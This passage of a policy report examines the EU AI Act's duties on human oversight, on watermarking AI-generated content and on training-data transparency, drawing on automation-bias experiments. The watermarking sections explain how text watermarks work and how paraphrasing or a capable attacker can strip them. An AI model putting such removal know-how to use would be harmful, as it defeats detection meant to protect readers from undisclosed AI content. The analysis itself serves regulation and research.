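Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair model eliminated this preference, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

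Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the participants were averse to algorithms, although this result looks like automation bias. Even when the model's advice clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They tended to follow the generic model when its advice matched their own preferences. These figures would have reassured a regulator who counted overrides as a sign of active oversight, but the overrides did not remove the discrimination.

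The stakes were low, since participants earned about €4 to €6, and speed at sums is a poor measure of job performance. Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest that real workplaces add another problem, because the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system, which an employer could provide.

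### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found more deference. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated language models, some of which favoured particular racial groups. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they worked alone or with a neutral model, but mirrored the model's bias when it had one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The results of the two hiring experiments differ on how closely people follow advice, but human judgement did not filter out the bias in either.

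Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, after ten correct ones had established trust, so the figures do not describe ordinary clinical work.

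Some people miss errors even when the right answer is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with each of its five answers already labelled correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. In one version the work deserved an 8. Teachers who believed a colleague had set the grade gave marks that were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who believed an AI had set it. The estimated gap in the regression was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the work deserved a 2, the supposed source of the grade made no significant difference. Reviewers may therefore be worst at correcting errors that hurt the person being assessed.

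### Two minutes per file

How good would a reviewer have to be? Suppose a benefits official has two minutes for each file and the system recommends the right yes-or-no decision 97 times in 100. In 1,000 files, about 33 hours of work, 30 recommendations are wrong and 970 are right. If the official catches a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides a share w of the right ones, the number of errors left is:

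30 × (1 − c) + 970 × w

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 30 of them wrong. Review by an official reduces the number of errors only if the official corrects more wrong decisions than they introduce by changing right ones.

| Right recommendations wrongly overridden | Errors added | Errors to catch to break even | Errors to catch to halve the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
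| 1% | 10 | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| 1.5% | 15 | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 2% | 19 | 19 of 30 | impossible |
| 3.1% | 30 | 30 of 30 | impossible |

A system that is 97% accurate makes 30 errors in 1,000 files. If the official reviewing its recommendations wrongly overrides more than 3.1% of the correct ones, review makes the results worse, even if the official catches every error. An official who ignored the recommendations and decided every file alone, with 90% accuracy, would make 100 errors. To be useful, an official who is less accurate than the system has to override rarely and only on good grounds, such as a document the system did not see.

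*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 online workers on a similar task, checking emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants spent 48 seconds on each item after the first three. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and 79% of participants rejected it.

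The participants were laypeople, and more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so a trained official should do better. But the official in the benefits case can make very few mistakes. Catching 31% of the wrong recommendations means catching about nine files, and more than nine wrong overrides among the 970 right recommendations would cancel the benefit.

In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect. When participants had to supply the right figure for anything they rejected, they rejected fewer items, including fewer of the wrong ones. Requiring staff to justify every override in writing might have the same effect.

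Boredom makes the job harder. The official will meet about one error an hour, and a specialist warned in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that people who check a mostly accurate system tend to stop paying attention. Checking every file also becomes less worthwhile as the system improves. At 99.7% accuracy, there will be one error every 11 hours, and the highest tolerable rate of wrong overrides will drop to 0.3%.

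The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a benefit does five times as much harm as wrongly granting one, it makes sense to review only the refusals and accept more wrong overrides.

A regulator would struggle to measure any of this from ordinary records. A random sample of 100 files contains about three of the system's errors, too few to distinguish an official who catches half of them from one who catches 80%. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a better method, planting errors and recording how operators respond. With 100 planted errors, an employer could estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Showing that wrong overrides stay below 1% would take about 300 files with known right answers, and no mistakes on any of them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight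 tests* argues that tests of oversight should be compulsory. Article 14 doesn't specify a catch rate or a limit on wrong overrides.

### Agents that take thousands of steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a long series of actions, so it may not produce a single output that a person can check. A recruitment agent might take 5,000 steps to search profiles, write to candidates, read their replies and book interviews. Reviewing each step for two minutes would take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If each step independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the agent would still take five wrong steps on average, and the chance of it taking none would be below 1%. Many wrong steps do no harm because the agent corrects them later, but a reviewer who looks at a step in isolation often cannot tell whether an error matters.

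The practical alternative is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as rejecting a candidate. Article 14 allows for this because it requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Reviewers are still subject to automation bias, especially if they receive dozens of approval requests a day.

An agent is also harder to override or stop than a system that only ranks candidates, because some of its actions, such as sending a rejection letter, cannot be undone. The Act requires a stop procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", but an agent stopped halfway may have invited some candidates and left others without an answer. Somebody has to decide in advance what a safe state would be for each task.

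### The defence of the duty

One defence of Article 14 is to read it as a duty to oversee systems rather than to check each output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* interprets it as requiring only that a human be able to override, not that one be present. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives some support to reading the article as a duty of system-level oversight. No single choice between two applicants proved discrimination, which became visible only when the researchers compared nearly 17,000 choices. A manager who sees selection rates by gender each month could notice a pattern that no individual recruiter would. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system.

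*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an interview tool that transcribes what applicants say and then evaluates them. The transcription is less accurate for some applicants. The person handling an interview can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant independently. A second layer of staff can switch off the evaluation for everyone, and a third can also propose fixes.

The duty also requires a stop function, which engineers know how to build for a screening tool. Without one, an employer that discovered a fault might have to halt all recruitment to suspend the tool. The EDPS checklist adds that operators should be able to pause the whole system without fear of reprisal.

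Finally, the duty makes somebody responsible. Green objects that this person tends to be a junior employee with little control over the system. Article 26 partly answers the objection by making the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training and authority. Working conditions also matter, because an official with two minutes per file and a daily target has a reason to agree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that staff whose employer measures their throughput be able to override the system without harming their careers.

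System-level oversight cannot replace every individual check. Overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation". Article 14(5) also requires two people to confirm each match separately before a deployer acts on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer wrongly confirms half of all false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm a quarter of them. But both reviewers compare the same two faces, and a resemblance that misleads one is likely to mislead the other, so the share of false matches that both confirm could be close to half.

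Monitoring also does little for someone the system has already turned down, who needs a way to appeal. Neither kind of oversight can make up for a poor system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, the EDPS advises against deploying it until its developers have fixed it.

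## Marking AI-generated content so that it can be detected

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output. It protects people who come across such material, such as a faked photograph or a chatbot's essay, whereas the duties on explanation and oversight protect people whom an AI system helps to judge. Unlike the high-risk duties, it already applies. It took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period under the Digital Omnibus on AI for providers of systems already on the market, which ended on 2 December. The maximum fine for failing to mark output is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

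### What Article 50(2) requires

The article covers AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Its first sentence requires providers to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". That sentence sets no limit on the duty, so it seems to require providers to achieve this result, not just to try. The second sentence requires the technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as this is technically feasible, taking into account the cost and the state of the art. A provider may therefore comply even if its marks sometimes fail, but not if it marks nothing.

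The European Commission (2026) defines the four requirements in guidelines published in July 2026. The table paraphrases the definitions and adds an example of how a provider might fall short of each.

| Requirement | What marking and detection must do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Enable people to tell the system's output from other content | The detector returns a code that a layperson cannot interpret |
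| Reliable | Identify unaltered content correctly | The detector flags an essay that a student wrote |
| Robust | Still identify the content after common changes and deliberate attacks | The mark disappears when somebody crops the image |
| Interoperable | Work across different companies' systems | A reader has to try every company's detector in turn |

The guidelines do not require a provider to use a technique that is still experimental or that nobody has developed yet. Feasibility is objective, however, so a provider cannot cite its own lack of skill or resources as an excuse.

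The provider must also supply a means of detection whose results people can read. Article 50(5) requires people to receive this information by the time they are first exposed to the content. A strict reading would be very hard to satisfy, because someone who merely looks at a picture learns nothing from a hidden mark. The guidelines instead treat "first exposure" as the moment when a person decides to check the content and opens the detector. This makes the duty achievable, but it doesn't help people who don't suspect the content is AI-generated. They depend on a separate duty in Article 50(4), which requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial.

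The guidelines do not require a mark on source code, single words and captions, or messages that only machines read. They also treat grammar correction and translation as minor editing, which the article exempts, but a summary or a substantial rewrite needs a mark.

### The Code of Practice

Six independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which appeared in June 2026 and gives practical steps for complying with the article. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code adequate. According to the Commission, a company that chooses other methods must show that they are adequate. National authorities will assess those methods case by case.

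By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's list. The list did not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, although Article 50(2) also applies to their systems in the EU. Signing does not prove compliance, but the law firm Reed Smith says authorities may count it in a company's favour when setting a fine.

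The Code is based on the view that, in most cases, no single marking technique can meet all four requirements. It therefore requires two layers of marking for images, audio, video and formatted documents.

One layer is signed metadata. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the date of a photograph. The provider adds a statement that the content is AI-generated and signs it with a secret cryptographic key, so anyone can check who made the statement and whether it has been altered. A valid signature is very strong evidence that the content is AI-generated, because human work will almost never carry one by accident. But the statement is attached to the file rather than to the picture, so a screenshot does not include it.

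The other layer is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. In an image, this might be tiny changes to many pixels, which a screenshot also copies. A watermark is harder to lose than metadata, but detection is statistical, so the detector will sometimes be wrong.

Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. It exempts "very short text" and requires a watermark on plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 words. Text therefore has the weakest protection, because it relies only on a watermark and watermarks work less well on text than on images.

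### Provisions that wait for better technology

Several parts of the Code are explicitly temporary because the tools or standards they need do not exist yet.

Providers must test their marks, but there is no agreed method for doing so. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, providers may use their own, subject to review by the authorities. The Code requires "low error rates" without giving a figure. It also lists changes that a mark should survive as far as is technically feasible, including paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and translation into another language and back. A provider that tests light rewording of long essays will report much better results than one that tests heavy rewording of short emails, and regulators have no common scale for comparing them.

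Because text detectors may produce misleading results, providers are allowed to restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, until more reliable detectors become the state of the art. This is a sensible precaution against false accusations, but it may leave ordinary readers, whom the article is supposed to help, with no way to check a text.

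The Code makes forensic detection optional. A forensic detector looks for signs of AI in content that carries no mark, for example by measuring how predictable the wording is. If this worked well, it would catch output from every model, including those whose makers ignore the law. The drafters judged that the technique was not mature enough to meet the article's requirements. OpenAI shelved its own classifier for AI-written text in 2023 because of low accuracy, Information Age reports.

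The Code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common way to query each other's detectors, put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, run a shared detector, or use a comparable method. Until then, a person with an anonymous text may have to guess which company's model wrote it. The European Commission expects its AI Office to review the Code at least every two years.

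### How a text watermark works

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software picks the next one, favouring those with high scores. Several tokens are often about equally suitable, and watermarking works by influencing the choice among them.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published one of the best-known schemes, the green-list method, in 2023. Before generating each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random and changes with the previous token. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens a little and picks the next token as usual. If only one continuation makes sense, as in "the capital of France is", the model produces it whatever its colour. Readers don't notice the difference,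 but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, even without access to the model.

A person who does not know the key will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on the green list, T the number of tokens in the text, and g the number that are green. The test score is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance. The bottom line is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of green tokens usually varies in unmarked text.

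If half the vocabulary is on the green list, a 200-token text would contain an average of 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has 30 more than expected, which gives a z-score of about 4.2. Only about one human text in 90,000 would score that high.

If somebody rewords the text and the count falls to 115, the surplus halves and z drops to about 2.1. Around 17 in 1,000 human texts reach that level by chance, so a university that treated it as proof would wrongly accuse about 170 of every 10,000 students who wrote their own essays. If the university required a z of 4, it would expect to wrongly accuse fewer than one of those 10,000 students, but it would miss almost every AI-written text that had been reworded this much.

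The next table shows that length makes a large difference, assuming that marked text averages 65% green tokens, that rewording reduces this to 57.5%, and that the detector requires a score of at least 4.

| Marked text | Average z | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, unchanged | 2.1 | about 2% |
| 200 tokens, unchanged | 4.2 | about 60% |
| 200 tokens, reworded | 2.1 | about 3% |
| 800 tokens, unchanged | 8.5 | nearly all |
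| 800 tokens, reworded | 4.2 | about 60% |

The surplus grows in proportion to the text's length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length, so a reworded text has to be four times as long as an unchanged one to get the same score. The table also shows why the Code treats short text differently. For a 50-token text to score 4, the software would have to make about 40 of the tokens green, often by choosing a worse word.

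The calculation assumes that whether each token is green is independent of the other tokens, which isn't always true of real text. If a human author repeats a phrase whose tokens happen to be green, every repetition adds to the surplus of green tokens, so a well-designed detector counts the phrase only once. Factual answers and standard legal clauses leave the model few choices of wording, which makes their watermark weaker than expected for their length.

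### What companies use now

A provider can make a watermark easier to detect by raising the green scores further, but this distorts the model's choices more. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2024, instead draws several candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which scores derived from a secret key decide each match. The winner becomes the next token. The detector later checks whether a text's tokens have unusually high scores. In one version, each token is exactly as likely to appear as it would be without the watermark, averaged over all possible keys. In a live trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

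Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a version of this method for its new Claude models and applies it worldwide, not only in Europe. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) summarises the reply of Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, to critics who object that any influence on a model's wording must make it worse. Bontcheva holds that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters discussed a threshold with the major providers and settled on 200 tokens. The trial at Google supports this view, although user ratings might not reveal a small loss of precision in, say, a contract.

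*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a 2023 follow-up study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, tested how well watermarks survive when people paraphrase the marked text. With the false-alarm rate set at one in 100,000, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark. This is promising for reworded reports but of little use for reworded emails or social media posts, which are usually shorter than that. The study tested the green-list method on models available in 2023, so it does not give an error rate for the systems that companies run today.

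False alarms also accumulate when many detectors check the same text. Suppose 50 companies each run a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a human-written text that goes through all 50 has nearly a 5% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A signpost that identifies the right detector would reduce this risk. If every query went to every company instead, each company would need a much stricter threshold to reduce it.

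Openness also conflicts with security. The guidelines favour detectors that anyone can run on their own device, which would help interoperability and privacy. But a watermark like Claude's depends on a secret key, as the Free Press Journal explains. Anyone who obtained the key could check whether an altered text still carried the mark, or write a text that falsely appeared to come from Claude. The Code therefore lets providers restrict access to a detector where uncontrolled use would compromise the marks. Better cryptography might ease this, but for now a provider that makes detection more open may have to accept a less robust watermark.

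Even a correct detection can mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude only to clean up or translate a human draft could end up with a marked document. The Commission's guidelines do not require a mark on such text, because the AI has not substantially changed the author's meaning. The watermark shows that the model chose the words but not whose ideas they express, so a newspaper that rejected the press release as AI-generated would be drawing a conclusion the test does not support.

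### A mathematical limit on watermarks

All these marks weaken when somebody changes the content, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that better engineering will not fully solve the problem. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, what the paper calls strong watermarks are impossible. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly reducing the quality of the output.

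The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered output is still a good response to the original request. The second is that the attacker can alter outputs in a way that preserves their quality reasonably often and can eventually lead to a wide range of other good responses. If both hold, the attacker can reach an equally good output that no longer carries the mark, without knowing the secret key or how the watermark works. Intuitively, watermarked responses are a small part of all the good responses a model could have given, so someone who can move freely among good responses will eventually leave that part.

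Zhang and colleagues also tested the argument on three existing text watermarks, including the green-list method, and removed all three with only a minor loss of quality. They expect the premises to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because more capable models are better at judging and altering content.

Marking can still be useful despite the theorem. The theorem concerns a determined attacker, whereas most people who copy a chatbot's answer make a few changes or none. It also allows for watermarks that are expensive to remove, which may be enough to discourage a spammer who needs thousands of texts a day. The first premise may fail where an attacker cannot judge quality, for example in a specialised technical document. The theorem also does not affect signatures on authentic material, such as a news agency's photographs, because the agency wants the signature to stay and a forger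 gains nothing by removing it.

If Article 50(2) required a mark that nobody could ever remove, providers could not comply wherever the theorem's premises hold. The words "technically feasible" prevent that result, but a regulator cannot use the theorem to determine how much resistance to attack is feasible.

### Models that anyone can download

A company that offers a chatbot over the internet controls the software that picks each token, so it can add a watermark to every answer. When a company publishes a model's weights instead, other people run the model on their own computers with software they choose. A watermark that works during token selection then appears only if the user's software adds it, so users can produce unmarked output without having to remove a watermark.

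Developers can try to put the watermark into the weights by training a model to imitate the output of a watermarked one. Researchers have shown that models can learn to do this, but the watermark can fade when somebody trains the model further on ordinary text. Further training is one of the main reasons people download models, so they could remove the watermark unintentionally.

The law also covers these models only in part. Article 50(2) applies to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or image generator, and the law firm William Fry stresses that systems under an open-source licence are fully subject to it. A model on its own is a component, and according to Reed Smith's summary of the guidelines, open-source components that do not amount to a complete system fall outside the duty. Anyone who builds a chatbot on a downloaded model must mark its output, but the company that published the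 model does not have to make this easy. The Code only encourages model developers to build in watermarking.

The Code's rule on tampering is also lighter for open-source releases. Other signatories must prohibit users from removing metadata marks, whereas the publisher of an open-source model or system only has to tell users in the documentation to leave the marks alone. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, called for stronger requirements on open-weight models in its comments on the second draft.

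Stronger requirements seem unlikely to achieve much technically. A publisher could release an open-weight model with watermarking switched on, which would cover users who keep the default settings. But nobody knows how to publish weights that produce good text only when the watermark is present, so a rule that demanded this would in effect prohibit open release. Whatever its merits, such a rule would govern who may publish models rather than how their output is marked.

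### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) leaves out text, the hardest case. It requires providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. Violations cost $5,000 each, and each day counts as a separate violation.

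A second law, AB 853, postponed these duties from January to August 2026 and extended the scheme to other companies. From 2027, large online platforms must check content for provenance data in a widely used format and show users what they find. Websites that offer models for download may not knowingly provide generative systems that do not add the required disclosures. That rule addresses open models more directly than Article 50(2), but a website can check only the version it hosts, and users can still change the software after downloading it. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users mark authentic recordings.

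China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, depend less on watermarks. Providers must put a hidden label in a file's metadata, but the rules only encourage them to add a digital watermark. Providers must also attach visible or audible labels to content that might confuse or mislead the public. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months.

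Chinese platforms have to look for the hidden label in a file's metadata and tell viewers the result. If the metadata show that content is AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If the metadata are missing but the uploader declares that AI was involved, the platform says that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated content. This graded approach suits uncertain evidence better than a simple yes or no. Companies can also easily meet the basic duty of writing a line of metadata. But metadata are easily lost, and the "suspected" category depends on forensic methods that the European Code considers immature.

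### Why imperfect marks may still be worth requiring

Most AI-generated content comes from people who have no reason to hide its origin, and many of them use a small number of large services. In a hypothetical example, 300 of every 1,000 images on a platform are AI-generated, 90% of those come from services that mark their output, and 80% of the marks survive until the image reaches the platform. The platform can then identify and label 216 of the 300. Of the 784 images without a label, 84 are AI-generated, or about 11%, compared with 30% before labelling. Marks can therefore make a feed more informative even if they are quite easy to lose.

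The European Commission's guidelines point to machine-readable marks as a way for very large platforms to label content automatically. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires these platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. Marks would also help researchers estimate how much AI-generated material is in circulation, since a known error rate matters less in a count of millions than in a judgement about one person.

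The duty has also led companies to use techniques they already had. Information Age reported that OpenAI had built a text watermark but held it back because people might circumvent it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in an October update that the company was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the Act. People could still circumvent the technology, but the law had made a partial solution compulsory, so a company no longer had to worry about losing users to competitors that marked nothing.

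The main objection is that the 84 unlabelled images are not a random selection. People who want to deceive have the strongest reason to avoid marks, so the unlabelled images are likely to include the most harmful content. Labels on the other images could also make the unlabelled ones more convincing. In a 2020 study of news headlines, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers considered the false ones without warnings more accurate. When Google signed the Code, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) raised a different concern, warning that many overlapping labels could confuse people and that more rules were arriving while the technical solutions were still developing.

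These are good reasons to be careful in presenting a detector's results. A detector that finds no mark should report only that, not that a human made the content. The same reasons are weaker grounds for not requiring marks at all, because viewers would then face the same deceptive images, plus hundreds of harmless AI-generated ones that were also unidentified.

The acceptable error rate depends on how the detection result is used. A platform that wrongly labels one holiday photograph in 10,000 as AI-generated can correct the mistake when the owner complains. A university that relies on a watermark to expel a student needs a far lower error rate, a long enough text and other evidence, such as earlier drafts. Article 50(2) requires the same four qualities for both uses, and the Code lets each provider set its own detection threshold.

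## Tracing training data and removing it from a model

A company may have to say what data it used to train a model, leave out works whose owners have refused, and delete a person's data on request. The first duty requires good records, which a developer can keep. The second requires software that recognises a work wherever a copy appears, and such software is only partly effective. The third, if the model is already trained, requires undoing a tiny part of a calculation that adjusted billions of weights, and the only dependable way to do this is to train the model again without that data.

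### Describing the data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain, depending on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
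|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones |
| Content licensed from its owners | Very little, since the owners already know |
| Other private datasets | The name if it is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider collected | The crawlers used, the period, the types of content, and the top 10% of domain names by volume |
| Users' data | Minimal information about which services it came from |
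| Output of other AI models | The names of those models if they are on the market |

Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domain names, or the top 1,000. No provider has to list individual works or the exact mix of sources, and providers report total size as one of three broad ranges. The law therefore does not require item-by-item documentation, a point Paul and Nandy accepted when they corrected their earlier reading.

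Small teams have shown that the summary is achievable. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) scored five documents against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss open models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A file that accompanied Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, at 33% and 25%. It resembled the template but didn't claim to follow it. Where the template requires providers to state whether they used public datasets, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

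In January 2026 the same researchers found no training data summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The duty to publish one had applied to new models since August 2025, although the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that well-funded companies can surely do what small open-source teams have done. That argument is persuasive, so the missing summaries were not evidence that the companies were unable to produce them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026.

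Even a complete summary may not help its reader. An illustrator's small website, for example, will rarely be among the top 10% of domains listed. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they collected content from an unlisted domain.

California's AB 2013 has required a similar "high-level summary" since 1 January 2026. The law applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 and lists 12 topics for the summary to cover, including the data's sources, its size, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that developers who rely on other people's datasets or models may be unable in practice to verify licences or find out whether the data includes personal information. The EU template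 avoids much of this problem because a company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to describe only the data it added.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025 over what it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law is too vague and compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports.

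The law therefore remains in force, but the first disclosures give little detail. Orr notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure lists broad categories of data, from which copyright holders can't tell whether their work was included.

### Finding out whether a summary is true

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out checks on whether specific works went into training. An outsider who has only the finished model would also struggle to check this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) explains that a model can memorise a text without repeating it, and that the same passage may have reached the model from several sources. Questioning a chatbot can't reveal whether the people in its training data had consented. Omissions are especially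 hard to detect, because the investigator has to guess what is missing before testing for it.

The usual test for a single item is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training set. Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than comparable new text. The simplest version of the test measures the model's average error, or loss, on a text x of T tokens:

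L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A low loss suggests the text was in the training set. But a standard contract clause has a low loss even if the model never saw that particular contract, so better versions of the test compare the loss with that of other models on the same text.

Several tests try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers often score them by the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In 2024 Michael Duan, Anshuman Suri and colleagues tried five such tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and publicly known training data, and most scores were below 0.6. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues used a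 test that took much more computing, because it involved training many comparison models, and it still scored below 0.7 under realistic conditions on models with up to a billion weights. Outsiders cannot measure how accurate these tests are on the leading companies' largest models, because the companies do not publish the training data.

A test with a score of 0.7 provides little evidence about a single text. If the familiarity of training texts and new texts follows bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags one new text in 100 would find only about six of every 100 training texts. The signal is weak because a large model typically trains on each text only once or a few times among trillions of words. Near-copies also make the two groups harder to separate, since a model may have trained on a quotation from an article but not on the article itself.

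Jie Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that measuring how often a test wrongly flags a text as training data requires texts that resemble the training data in every way except that the model never saw them. Once a model has been trained, there is usually no reliable way to obtain such texts. Articles published after training, for example, discuss different events, so a test may detect their date rather than their absence from the training set.

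Zhang and colleagues recommend planting evidence in advance. An author generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in a web page. A later model that wasn't trained on the page has only a one in 1,000 chance of assigning that string a higher probability than the other 999. This gives the test a sound false-positive rate, but the method can't help with works already online, and a model may not memorise a string it sees only once.

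Getting a model to reproduce a text, known as extraction, is strong evidence that the model was trained on it. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. However, few works are copied online as often as Harry Potter, and a failed extraction does not prove that a text was absent from the training data.

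The lack of proof about training data has already mattered in court. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026), the Court's adviser in the case, considers the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google used those articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. The opinion does not bind the Court.

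A regulator with access to the developer's stored data could search it for the articles, but would still have to establish that the developer had handed over everything. Researchers have proposed that developers save copies of the model during training so that an inspector can retrace parts of the process, but the inspector would need far more access than a public summary provides.

### Why an opt-out does not follow the work

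Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find patterns. Developers rely on this exception to train models, although the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether it covers training. Rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires providers to have a policy to "identify and comply with" these reservations, including through state-of-the-art technologies.

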